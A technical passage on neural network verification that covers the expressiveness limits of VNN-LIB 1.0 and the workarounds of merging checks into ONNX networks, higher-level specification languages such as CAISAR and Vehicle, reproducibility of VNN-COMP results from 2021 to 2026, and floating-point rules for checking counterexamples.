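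Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write out what they take to be the general form of a VNN-LIB 1.0 property. If every input lies between two constants, then every output lies between two constants, and one chosen output is lower than certain others. This is slightly too narrow, since competition files also allow an `or` of cases. Even so, five kinds of property don't fit:

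| Property | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| output compared with input | a controller stays close to a linear formula | no comparison mixes X and Y |
| nonlinear function | the power on a line depends on a sine | linear arithmetic only |
| two runs of one network | a wider database query never gets a lower estimate | one set of inputs and outputs |
| two networks | a compressed network stays close to the original | one network per query |
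| several input tensors | an image plus a list of measurements | one input, numbered from X_0 |

On paper, the linear arithmetic of SMT-LIB allows `(<= Y_0 X_0)`, but designers couldn't rely on the tools to accept such a line.

Constant bounds can sometimes replace a relation between input and output. The cGAN benchmark uses a network that draws a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, followed by a second network that estimates the distance from the image. The estimate should match the request, but each property file only requires the estimate to stay within a fixed interval when the request lies in a slightly narrower one with the same centre. For example, if the request can range from 0.49 to 0.51 and the estimate from 0.48 to 0.52, a request of 0.49 may produce an estimate of 0.52. The file therefore allows an error of 0.03, although the estimate's interval is only 0.01 wider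 on each side.

A designer can also handle several input tensors fairly easily by joining them into one long input and splitting it again inside the graph, but the verifier must then support the operators that split it.

### Inputs among the outputs

The LinearizeNN benchmark, by Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They had approximated the network with a set of linear formulas, each for its own region, and wanted to check the margin of error:

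A·x + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + u.

Here x holds the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scenery. The permitted output range depends on x, so a pair of constants can't describe it. In the account that Ladner and colleagues reprint, the designers cite "the VNN-LIB limitation" and add a skip connection and a linear layer to the network. The skip connection carries the inputs past the other layers to the linear layer, which combines them with the output.

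With one input, the formula 2x + 1 and a margin of 0.1, the new layer would compute

z = f(x) − 2x − 1,

and the property file would need only this:

```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y_0 -0.1))
  (and (>= Y_0 0.1))
))
```

Y_0 now stands for z. Apart from rounding, the new query has the same answer as the original question, but it is harder for some methods than for others. Suppose f(x) is exactly 2x + 1 and x runs from 0 to 1. A tool that tracks only ranges finds that f(x) and 2x + 1 both lie between 1 and 3, so it can conclude only that z is between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks how each value depends on x cancels the two terms and finds that z is 0.

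The formula's coefficients are now part of the ONNX file, so anyone who wants to test a different formula has to edit the network.

### Physics inside the graph

The ml4acopf benchmark comes from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos. Its networks predict solutions to the standard power-grid problem of meeting demand cheaply without breaking physical limits. The benchmark tests whether any prediction in a region of demands violates the power balance at a node, or a limit on lines, generators or voltages, by more than a set tolerance.

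These checks need trigonometry. In the textbook model of a line without losses, the power that flows from node 1 to node 2 is

P = B·V₁·V₂·sin(θ₁ − θ₂),

where B is a constant of the line, and V and θ are the voltages and phase angles at its ends. VNN-LIB 1.0 has neither the sine nor the products. The designers therefore attached a second component to the predictor, which computes the size of each violation. The property file can then compare that size with the tolerance.

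The predictor uses only Gemm and Relu, but the checking component adds sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. Verifiers had to support these operations because the property language could not express the checks. According to the teams' own lists for 2026, nine of the thirteen tools entered ml4acopf, whereas twelve entered LinearizeNN, whose extra layers are linear.

The cersyve benchmark combines even more parts. It concerns safety certificates for controllers. In outline, a certificate is a function V that marks some states of a system as safe, for example those with V(x) ≤ 0. No marked state may break the safety constraint, and the system must never move from a marked state to an unmarked one:

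if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(g(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.

Here π is the controller and g gives the next state. The condition uses the certificate twice, with the controller and the system's dynamics in between. Yujie Yang and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, merge the certificate, controller, dynamics and constraints into one ONNX file whose input is the state. Each property file contains bounds on the state and two output inequalities, one for each condition. The input region is the whole bounded state space, not a small box around one example.

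Some of the nine control tasks have nonlinear dynamics, but Ladner and colleagues list only fully connected layers, residual connections and Relu. The merged files presumably contain piecewise linear approximations of those dynamics, as in the LSNC benchmark.

### Monotonicity as a pair of copies

Before running a query, a database estimates how many rows it will return. An estimator should never predict fewer rows for films made before 2020 than for films made before 2015. *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2022) turned this requirement into a verification problem. Checking it doesn't require the true row counts, because the property compares two predictions.

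Their construction, the dual-model, places two copies of the network side by side. It splits a double-length input between them and outputs the difference. For the small network f(x) = Relu(x) − Relu(x − 1) from the first section, the merged graph is:

```
Input:        float[1,2] x
Initializer:  float[1,2] W1 = [[1, 1]]
              float[2]   b  = [0, -1]
              float[2,1] W2 = [[1], [-1]]

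u, v = Split(x)
h1 = MatMul(u, W1)      h2 = MatMul(v, W1)
s1 = Add(h1, b)         s2 = Add(h2, b)
r1 = Relu(s1)           r2 = Relu(s2)
y1 = MatMul(r1, W2)     y2 = MatMul(r2, W2)
d  = Sub(y1, y2)

Output:       float[1,1] d
```

The property is that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. The condition x ≤ x′ compares two inputs, which a box can't express. He and colleagues put a fixed threshold between the two inputs instead, so that one query stops before 2015 and the other goes beyond it. With a threshold of 1, the property file is:

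```
(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; the lower input, x
(declare-const X_1 Real)   ; the higher input, x'
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; the difference f(x) - f(x')

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 2.0))

(assert (> Y_0 0.0))
```

The answer is unsat. On the first interval f(x) = x, which is at most 1, and on the second f(x′) is always 1.

The strict `>` matters much more here than in a robustness file. At x = x′ = 1, both copies return the same number, so the difference is zero, and with `>=` the answer would be sat for any network. Some parsers reject strict inequalities. A designer can avoid them by writing `(>= Y_0 0.001)`, but this excludes any decrease smaller than 0.001.

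The published definitions also differ on ties. The 2022 paper by He and colleagues requires the wider query to get a strictly higher estimate. By 2024, Lin, He and colleagues accepted equal estimates in *NN4SysBench*. One passage in the 2022 paper reverses the inequality, so that the narrower query gets the higher estimate. A verifier would process a file with that mistake without reporting an error.

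The threshold also weakens the property. A network that dips between 1.2 and 1.4 but stays above 1 passes the test, because the file contains no comparison between two points on the same side of the threshold. A designer can cover every pair by using x and a distance d ≥ 0 as inputs and computing x′ = x + d in the graph. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) generalizes this idea, using auxiliary networks to generate the pairs of inputs to compare.

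That version is harder to prove. Both outputs of the example lie between 0 and 1, so their separate ranges allow a difference of up to 1. Cutting x into pieces of width w reduces the bound only to w, so proving a margin of 0.001 takes about a thousand pieces. To do better, the verifier has to track how both outputs depend on the same x.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* includes monotonicity checks for the row estimators. In the 2025 edition, Kaulen and colleagues also list these checks for networks that choose video quality. Lin and colleagues report 154 input values for the smaller row estimator and 308 for its dual-model, but 103,000 parameters for both, so the dual-model's two copies evidently share one set of weights.

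Lin and colleagues extend the same method to longer sequences. Their requirement is that a network controlling internet traffic raises its sending rate after several steps of good conditions. To express this, they chain copies of the network, feeding each output into the next copy. Chaining lengthens the longest path through the graph from 6 operators to 40.

### Costs and defence

Roy and colleagues object to merging for two reasons. First, the verifier checks a dual-model that nobody deploys, since a deployed row estimator handles one query at a time. The proof carries over to the deployed estimator only if the merge is correct, and a mistake in the merged part is hard to spot. Second, anyone who reads `(> Y_0 0.0)` has to open a binary ONNX file to find out what `Y_0` means.

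Their other reason is efficiency. If a verifier proves that f never exceeds 1 for the first copy, the same bound holds for the second copy over the same region. But a merged file doesn't declare that the copies are identical, so the tool does the work twice unless it discovers this itself. (VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the query declare it.)

Merging networks can also cause numerical problems. In the 2021 version of the NN4Sys database lookup, the designers joined two stages of networks with "hand crafted layers", as Bak et al. report. He et al., who later switched to a single network, say the merged network was numerically unstable during verification. Such layers could cause this because imitating a switch with ReLUs requires a very steep slope. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so with a slope of a million, the smallest possible rounding step changes the switch's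 output by about a tenth of its range.

Some tools can't handle the extra operators. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Marabou verified ordinary properties of the smallest video network but not the monotonicity of its dual-model. They attribute many of the gaps in Marabou's results to operators such as slicing. α,β-CROWN could run the dual-models for all three applications. For the smaller row estimator, it took an average of 35.1 seconds on monotonicity and 12.3 seconds on ordinary properties. For the larger estimator, monotonicity took 125 seconds and ordinary properties took 150. These times don't isolate how much time merging adds, because the two groups of files test different properties.

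The argument for merging is that nobody could otherwise have entered these properties in the competition. He et al. wrote in 2022 that verification tools did not support monotonicity, and that native support would be better than their own construction. Lin et al. publish two versions of their benchmarks. The "vanilla" version keeps the original networks and the properties an ideal verifier should handle, and the "compatible" version is for existing tools.

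### Readable specifications that compile to queries

Cordeiro and colleagues see the workarounds as symptoms of a badly designed language. They criticise VNN-LIB 1.0 for its limited expressiveness, its long files, its lack of a formal definition and its lack of a link to data sets. The missing link matters for robustness, which people usually want around every example in a training set. With thousands or millions of examples, nobody can write the region around each one into a single file by hand.

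They also describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities people reason about and the numbers a network receives. ACAS Xu property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. On the network's scale that limit is about 3.991, and a reader of the property file can't tell where the number comes from.

Binary inputs are also awkward to specify in VNN-LIB. Each should be exactly 0 or 1, but every `or` that enforces this doubles the number of cases. People therefore usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1, so a verifier may report a counterexample in which a binary input is 0.97. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this by moving the condition into the network. An extra output is positive whenever some input isn't binary, and the property file requires that output to be at most zero.

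Cordeiro and colleagues' answer is a higher-level language that a program compiles into queries. They discuss two prototypes, CAISAR and Vehicle. Julien Girard-Satabin co-wrote both their paper and the one on CAISAR. In CAISAR's language, the monotonicity property could read:

```
goal monotone:
  let f = Model.read_model "f.onnx" in
  forall x x'.
    Vector.has_length x 1 -> Vector.has_length x' 1 ->
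    0.0 .<= x[0] .<= 2.0 -> 0.0 .<= x'[0] .<= 2.0 ->
    x[0] .<= x'[0] ->
    (f @@ x)[0] .<= (f @@ x')[0]
```

The symbol `@@` applies a network to an input. The user writes "for every", names the ONNX file and can apply it twice. Since version 2.0, which OCaml's change log dates to June 2024, CAISAR can do the merging itself. Alberti and colleagues give the example of a condition on two networks,

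nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0.

CAISAR builds a third network that computes the whole left-hand side, so the remaining condition is nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0. The verifier still receives a merged file, but the user no longer has to build it by hand.

Alberti and colleagues also provide the most direct measurement of what merging costs. They stated the ten ACAS Xu properties in the original units and had CAISAR build the conversion into the network. The questions were the same as in the usual files, but the results were not:

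| Tool | Usual files | Conversion inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 of 10 answered | 2 answered, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 10 of 10 answered | 7 answered, 3 crashes |
| Marabou | 7 of 10 answered | none, because Concat is unsupported |

Marabou's Python version reported counterexamples to three properties that hold. Part of the slowdown arises because CAISAR splits the input into single numbers and rejoins them, while verifiers are fastest on large tensors. Unit conversion is linear, so a compiler could fold it into the first layer, as DNNV does with batch normalisation.

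Verifiers may still fail to prove a property that can be stated. Alberti and colleagues asked whether the outputs of two networks with five inputs ever differ by more than 0.125, and every tool they tried ran out of time.

Vehicle splits a property into several queries and combines the answers. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* gives the example that f(x) is at least 0.5 for every x and at least 0.75 for some x. The first part holds if a search for a violation returns unsat, and the second holds if a search for an example returns sat. A single VNN-LIB file cannot encode both searches. Vehicle can write its queries for Marabou or in VNN-LIB format, but Marabou is the only verifier it can run directly.

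The ml4acopf benchmark would still have needed its extra component if it had been written in Vehicle or CAISAR. Vehicle rejects properties that multiply variables together, and CAISAR moves only simple linear arithmetic into the network. Vehicle also can't handle a "for every" that contains a "there is", such as the claim that every output value has some input that produces it, because a verifier searches for one input that satisfies a query, and no single input could refute that claim.

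## Public benchmark repositories and repeatable runs, 2021 to 2026

Designers sometimes build part of a property into the network, so an outsider needs the benchmark files, not just a written description, to repeat an experiment. VNN-COMP's organisers publish these files on GitHub, with one repository for a year's benchmarks and another for its results.

### What the organisers and teams publish

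| Published item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Networks, properties and instance lists | give another tool the same questions |
| Generation scripts and random seeds | rebuild the property files or draw new ones |
| Each tool's repository and commit | get the version that competed |
| Installation, preparation and run scripts | start the tool the way the organisers did |
| One results file per tool | look up the outcome on every instance |
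| Scoring scripts | recompute the ranking, also under other rules |

Researchers have used the results files for analyses beyond the official ranking. When Kaulen and colleagues applied a second scoring scheme to the 2025 results, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, reanalyses the 2022 results to measure how much the tools overlap in the instances they solve. The verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not.

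The chapter uses two measures of overlap between tools, which total scores don't show. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that no other tool solves. Its Shapley value is the average number of instances it adds when the tools are combined one by one in random order. Suppose tools A and B solve the same 100 instances and tool C solves 60 others. A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0 and a Shapley value of 50, because whichever is added first contributes all 100. C scores 60 on both measures, although it solves the fewest instances.

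For the 2026 edition, VNN-COMP asked benchmark proposers for "seed-based instance generation". A seed is the number that starts a random generator, so the same script and seed should make the same choices each time. In Collins Aerospace's aircraft maintenance benchmark, for instance, networks estimate a component's remaining life from sensor readings. A script picks readings at random from the test data and builds a property around each one, for example by letting between 2 and 16 of the inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Anyone with the script can reuse the original seed to rebuild the old instances or change it to generate new ones of the same kind.

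Changing the random seed is not always enough to produce a comparable new benchmark. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every image that a simple bounding method could verify, so anyone who draws new images has to repeat that filtering or will end up with an easier benchmark. For the two-level lattice networks, the time limit determines how many of the 240 generated networks enter the benchmark (32 in 2026), so regenerating it with a shorter limit may produce a different set. ACAS Xu has ten fixed properties and no random draw.

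### Which version of the tool

Ladner and colleagues give a commit, which identifies one exact state of a code repository, for twelve of the thirteen tools of 2026. The thirteenth is α,β-CROWN, whose developers keep a separate repository for the competition version and ask people to use the main version for anything else.

The Agate entry illustrates why the commit matters. A last-minute bug made the submitted version write invalid counterexamples, which contributed to 955 penalised answers and a score of zero. David Shriver has since fixed the bug. Anyone who installs the current version should get a better tool, but checking the published score requires the old one. (Its full source is available only on request.)

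NeuralSAT's entry is harder to interpret because Ladner and colleagues list the same commit for 2026 as Kaulen and colleagues did for 2025. The team may have entered the same program both years, which was possible because NeuralSAT took part only in the regular track, where every benchmark still had a VNN-LIB 1.0 version. If so, its drop from second to fourth place reflects changes in the other tools, the benchmarks and the rules. Alternatively, the team may have updated the program but not the listed commit, in which case the commit doesn't identify the version that produced the 2026 results.

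Benchmark sources are less well documented than tools. Of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, only the lattice benchmark is listed with a specific commit. ACAS Xu has no link, and the other 21 have links to repositories whose contents may change. This affects anyone who regenerates a benchmark from its source, but not a rerun on the files in the competition's own repository.

### From rented machines to a local server

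Since 2021 the VNN-COMP organisers have run every tool themselves on cloud machines, using scripts from the teams. By 2025 the installation script had to work without human help, including obtaining any licences the tool needs. Teams could create an account on a website hosted at the Technical University of Munich and submit a benchmark or a tool. The system runs the submission and returns the results file to the team, so developers can find a broken installation before the final evaluation.

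These trial runs cost the organisers money. The time limits of all 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so a tool that ran out of time on every instance would occupy a machine for about six days. Thirteen such tools would take 80 days. In 2026 the organisers therefore released the evaluation platform. A team can install it on its own server, where it uses a Docker container to run the same sequence of steps as on the cloud machines. Ladner and colleagues intend it mainly for testing before submission, and hope it will also make moving the competition off Amazon's cloud easier.

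A container packages a program with its libraries and settings, so the program finds the same software on any computer. The host machine still supplies the processor, memory and graphics card, and normally the graphics driver. A local run can therefore follow the competition's procedure but may run at a different speed. The platform also can't restore parts of an old submission that are no longer online, such as a library that the submission's installation script downloads.

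### Getting the same answer

If an outsider runs the same commit on the same files with the same time limit, most answers should match the published ones. Exceptions are likeliest where a tool nearly ran out of time or found a counterexample by luck. NNV, for instance, begins with a fixed number of simulations and turns to slower methods of proof only if they find no violation. Imagine a search that tries 1,000 random points in a region where a thousandth of the points violate the property. It finds a violation with probability

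1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Unless the program fixes its seed, more than a third of the reruns would miss the counterexample and depend on the slower methods.

The guarantee behind an "unsat" result can also depend on the hardware. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. They entered it on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, and their 2026 description limits this claim to CPU runs. Rerunning the 2026 version on a CPU may produce the same "unsat" with a stronger guarantee, or it may time out.

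Matching answers show that a run is repeatable, but not that an "unsat" is true, because a program with a faulty bounding rule will usually make the same mistake again. If ACT repeated its 200 "unsat" answers on the image transformers, they would still be in doubt. Better evidence would come from a second tool that proves the same properties by a different method.

Outsiders have run several of these tools on the public files. Alberti and colleagues tested nnenum, PyRAT and Marabou on ACAS Xu, which confirms that the tools work outside the competition. They were comparing two ways of writing the properties, though, and did not aim to reproduce competition results line by line.

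Licences are a practical obstacle to reruns. The seven highest-placed tools of 2026 all depend on commercial or closed software for at least part of their work:

| Place in 2026 | Tool | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Gurobi, for certain benchmarks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | a licence for PyRAT itself |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Gurobi |
| 5 | NNV | MATLAB |
| 6 | CORA | MATLAB |
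| 7 | Bright | Gurobi |
| 8 | n2v | no licence |

Gurobi is a commercial optimisation program. Bright's and Vibecheck's own entries mention it, but Ladner and colleagues' summary table lists no licence for either tool, so a researcher who relies on the table may discover the licence requirement only during installation. PyRAT is closed source. Academics can get a free research licence, which lets them repeat a run but not inspect the code to find the cause of a suspicious answer. NNV's developers wrote n2v, a successor in Python, partly to make their methods easier for others to adopt.

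### Getting the same running time

Running times are much harder to reproduce than answers because they depend on the processor, the graphics card and whatever else the machine is doing. In 2026, start-up took between 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 10.9 seconds for ACT, which matters a great deal for an instance that takes two seconds to solve. SobolBox stores its sample points and computed bounds for later runs, so an identical second run on the same computer can be faster.

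Since 2025 the competition has given no points for speed, so small differences in time no longer affect the ranking. Large differences still do, because a verifier can time out on a slower machine. In 2021, α,β-CROWN proved an ACAS Xu property in 64.8 seconds, within the 116-second limit. On a machine half as fast, it would take about 130 seconds and time out, while nnenum, which was about ten times as fast as α,β-CROWN, would still finish in time. A researcher who ran both on the slower machine could wrongly conclude that only nnenum can prove the property.

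The published times can therefore show which tool was faster on the organisers' machines, although teams choose between several types of machine. Researchers can't use these times to determine whether a new tool is faster than an old one if the new tool ran elsewhere. They have to run both on the same computer, and the licences become a problem again.

### Comparing a new tool with published results

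It is tempting to skip the reruns, run only the new tool and copy the other tools' results from the competition. This works best for solved instances with plenty of time to spare, and only if the benchmark is really the same. ACAS Xu is the safest choice. It had 186 instances and a limit of 116 seconds in both 2021 and 2026. Other benchmarks have changed more than their names suggest:

| Benchmark | Difference between versions |
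|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | four networks in 2022, two in the version named for 2024 |
| NN4Sys | several networks joined together for the database lookup in 2021, one larger network later |
| cGAN | named for 2026, but its source link leads to a repository named for 2023 |
| Lattice networks | the selection depends on the time limit |

The competition's directory name for NN4Sys contains no year. A paper that reports results "on NN4Sys" without naming the edition does not make clear which networks the tool verified.

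The written descriptions don't always settle such questions either, although the ONNX files contain the correct input sizes. Ladner and colleagues' overview of the benchmarks lists the YOLO object detector with 1 to 308 inputs, which are the numbers for NN4Sys, but the detector's 3 × 52 × 52 image has 8,112 values. The overview also lists the TinyImageNet network with 9,408 inputs, while the network's designers describe images of 64 × 64 × 3, or 12,288 values.

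Format versions are only partly recorded. Ladner and colleagues list the VNN-LIB versions available for each benchmark, but not the opsets of its networks. Their results tables also omit which property file each tool used. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0, and a tool could fall back on the 1.0 file if it couldn't handle something in the 2.0 file. An outsider has to inspect a tool's scripts or run it to find out which file it read.

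Results from different years aren't directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. On the traffic-sign networks, both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT had fewer valid counterexamples in 2026 than in 2023. Both programs had changed, but the organisers had also tightened the rules for accepting a counterexample, so the drop probably doesn't mean that both tools simply got worse.

Overall scores are even less comparable. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, and the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, so the maximum score rose from 1,600 to 2,400. The number of solved instances is no better, because one benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of the regular track's 3,373 instances. A tool that solved all of safeNLP and nothing else would solve almost twice as many instances as SobolBox but get less than a quarter of its score. Comparing results benchmark by benchmark is more useful,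 and comparing them instance by instance is better still.

Even a valid comparison on one benchmark may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Konstantin Kaulen's 2026 benchmark illustrates this because its description includes the results from before the selection. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%. The benchmark consists of 60 of these properties, chosen to cover every range of difficulty, and 18 of them (30%) had timed out. A tool's success rate on the benchmark is therefore much lower than it would be on the full set. The benchmark is deliberately harder because easy instances don't separate good tools from very good ones.

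Another way to get harder questions is to rewrite old ones. ReluSplitter takes an instance from an earlier benchmark, such as ACAS Xu, and changes the network without changing the function it computes. It targets neurons that are easy to verify because their input never changes sign within the region. If z lies between 1 and 3, for example, Relu(z) is just z, and a verifier can treat it as an ordinary linear step. The following expression also equals z:

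2 + Relu(z − 2) − Relu(2 − z).

Both ReLUs now have inputs that can be positive or negative, so the verifier may have to split a region that previously needed no splitting. The benchmark includes both the original and rewritten networks, with a time limit three times as long for the rewritten ones. The property file and the correct answer are the same for both, so a tool that solves only the original has trouble with how the network is written. A tool with published success on ACAS Xu may therefore fail on the rewritten copy.

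Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Until those exist, the most reliable way to measure progress is to run old and new commits of a verifier on the same files and machine.

### Tuning to known instances

Public files also let developers tune their tools to the benchmarks. The organisers have tried to limit this. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, participants had to choose their tools' settings before the final test instances became public. But developers usually know the networks earlier, and new images for a familiar network are similar to the old ones.

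Teams differ in how much they tune their tools for each benchmark. NNV's developers choose its method of analysis for each one. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning, and the only benchmark-specific change in Agate was to process large networks in smaller batches. A tuned result shows what developers can achieve with their own tool, and an outsider may achieve less on a new network. Ladner and colleagues also aim to reduce tuning in future editions.

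Kaulen's SuperSimple, a 2026 entry, gives a rough idea of what a non-expert could achieve. It first searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries two published bounding methods without splitting the region. It needs no licence and ran on a machine without a graphics card. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%, against 94% for α,β-CROWN. Most of the gap is in proofs. SuperSimple found 1,007 violations to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to its 1,982. Better algorithms and hardware explain some of that difference, so tuning can't explain all of it. SuperSimple also received penalties for 14 answers, so its simplicity did not guarantee soundness.

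### Two uses of the public files

MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, ships a worked example that runs α,β-CROWN on the ACAS Xu benchmark. The example shows that the benchmark has become useful for teaching, and that a user of commercial software can run a leading verifier on the competition's files without rebuilding the networks. MathWorks is not fully independent of the competition, because it helped pay for the competition's computing in 2026.

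Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines several known techniques, including bound propagation, set-based analysis and integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck came second in both tracks. In the regular track, it solved 3,108 instances, compared with α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and was one of the five tools without a penalised answer. Bak's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh.

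The public repositories suit development with coding assistants, which can produce a new version of a program quickly, but the new version still needs testing. Past editions offer thousands of instances with the answers of several tools. Developers can check any counterexample by running the network on it, and a counterexample already published by another tool can expose a wrong proof in the same way. Without these files, the developers of a new verifier would have to build such a test collection themselves.

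Bak has developed verifiers for years, is one of the general chairs of VNN-COMP, and helped design three of the 2026 benchmarks. Such experience helps in choosing which techniques to combine and in noticing results that look too good, so not everyone with a coding assistant could have done the same.

The ranking also doesn't show how well Vibecheck would do on networks its developers had never seen. Its score in the extended track is some evidence that it works on more than the older benchmarks. Four of the six benchmarks there were new in 2026, and Vibecheck got 574 of 600 points overall, so it earned at least 374 of the 400 points on the new ones. However, teams had discussed the new benchmarks in public from April to June, before tools were due in mid-July. A stricter test would freeze the published commit, draw new instances with new seeds and add a few networks that no team has worked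 with.

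## Checking counterexamples across tools and machines, 2021 to 2026

The same ONNX network can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. An input that barely violates the property on one machine may therefore satisfy it on another, so running the network doesn't always settle whether a counterexample is valid.

### The counterexample file

A tool that answers "sat" also writes down the input it found, in a notation similar to VNN-LIB. Take again the two-input network with y₀ = 1 + Relu(x₀ − x₁) and y₁ = 2·Relu(x₀ + x₁ − 1), whose property fails when y₀ ≤ y₁. For the corner (1, 1) of the unit square, the file could look like this:

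```
sat
((X_0 1.0)
 (X_1 1.0)
 (Y_0 1.0)
 (Y_1 2.0))
```

The organisers check that the X values lie in the region, run the ONNX file on them with ONNX Runtime, and check the resulting outputs against the property file. They ignore the Y values. According to Kaulen and colleagues, some tools had left out the Y values or had written numbers that differed from ONNX Runtime's, and the rules were ambiguous about how to handle these cases.

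Ignoring the Y values also makes the check stricter. If a tool misreads an attribute when it imports the network, it works on a different function. Its own outputs would show a violation, but ONNX Runtime's probably would not, and the organisers would reject the answer.

For 2026 the organisers fixed the software versions at ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12. They replayed each tool's counterexamples on the processor of the machine type its team had chosen, so counterexamples from nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple ran on a different type of machine from those of the other ten tools.

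### Why the same file gives different numbers

Computers run most networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every step. Many verifiers nevertheless treat the same networks as functions over exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues point out that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. A network that only adds its three inputs is enough to show this. Let the property be y ≤ 0.6 and the input (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). In 64-bit arithmetic:

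(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

This input violates the property on a machine that adds from left to right, but not on one that adds the last two numbers first. Neither machine is faulty. In exact arithmetic, the sum is 0.6, so the input satisfies the property.

A neuron in a real network may add up thousands of products. Processors speed this up by splitting the sum into parts and adding the parts in parallel. The split depends on the chip and the software library, so the rounded result can vary between machines. The differences are usually tiny, but many counterexample searches stop as soon as they find an input whose output crosses the limit, so that output tends to be very close to the limit.

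Rounding errors can also be large. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) chose architectures and weights that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. They also took a pretrained network and efficiently found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. The second result is more worrying for ordinary users because the network's weights were not chosen to cause errors.

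Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model rounding either accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations. A tool can be conservative about its own calculations with fairly little extra work, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Allowing for the network's rounding on any machine loosens the bounds more. For a sum of 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 50, the standard worst-case error in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.003. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but a tool that allows for the worst case in every layer returns "unknown" more often.

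The problem affected the competition's results in 2025. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs had been valid counterexamples on one machine but caused no violation on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, first with zero tolerance and then with a small one. The second scoring swapped NNV and nnenum in fifth and sixth place but changed no other position, so borderline counterexamples mattered much more that year for individual instances than for the ranking.

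### From the old tolerance to the 2026 rule

Earlier editions had accepted a counterexample if it broke the constraints of the property file by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain why they gave this up: a tolerance on the input region changes the question. The two-input network makes this easy to see. Let both inputs range from 0 to 0.74998. Then x₀ + x₁ is at most 1.49996, so

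y₁ ≤ 2 × 0.49996 = 0.99992 < 1 ≤ y₀,

and the correct answer is unsat. Now widen the box by 10⁻⁴ on each side. At the new corner (0.75008, 0.75008), y₁ is 1.00032 and y₀ is 1, so the answer becomes sat. With a tolerance of this size, one tool could have earned points for a proof and another for a counterexample to the same property.

In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output:

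| Input | Output in ONNX Runtime | Points | Effect on another tool's "unsat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the region | meets the constraints exactly | 10 | refutes it |
| in the region | misses them by at most 10⁻⁴ | 10 | none |
| in the region | misses them by more | −150 | none |
| outside the region | any | −150 | none |

Under this rule, the point (0.75008, 0.75008) does not count as a counterexample. The corner of the original box, (0.74998, 0.74998), gives y₀ = 1 and y₁ = 0.99992. It misses the condition y₀ ≤ y₁ by 0.00008, so it counts as "correct with tolerance". A tool that reports it gets 10 points, and so does a tool that proves the property, even though the two answers contradict each other. A counterexample that holds only within the tolerance no longer causes a proof to be marked wrong.

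An exact check of the input can reject a counterexample because of rounding. In ACAS Xu property 1, the upper bound of the first input is 0.6798577687, which has no exact 32-bit representation. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.6798577905, which is slightly too large. If a tool stores an input at this bound in 32 bits and writes out all its digits, the value exceeds the bound in the file by 2 × 10⁻⁸ and fails the check. The tool can avoid this by using the next smaller 32-bit number.

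The output tolerance is absolute, so it suits some networks better than others. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a single rounding step in an output of that size exceeds the tolerance. The same tolerance is very loose for a network whose outputs differ only in the fourth decimal place.

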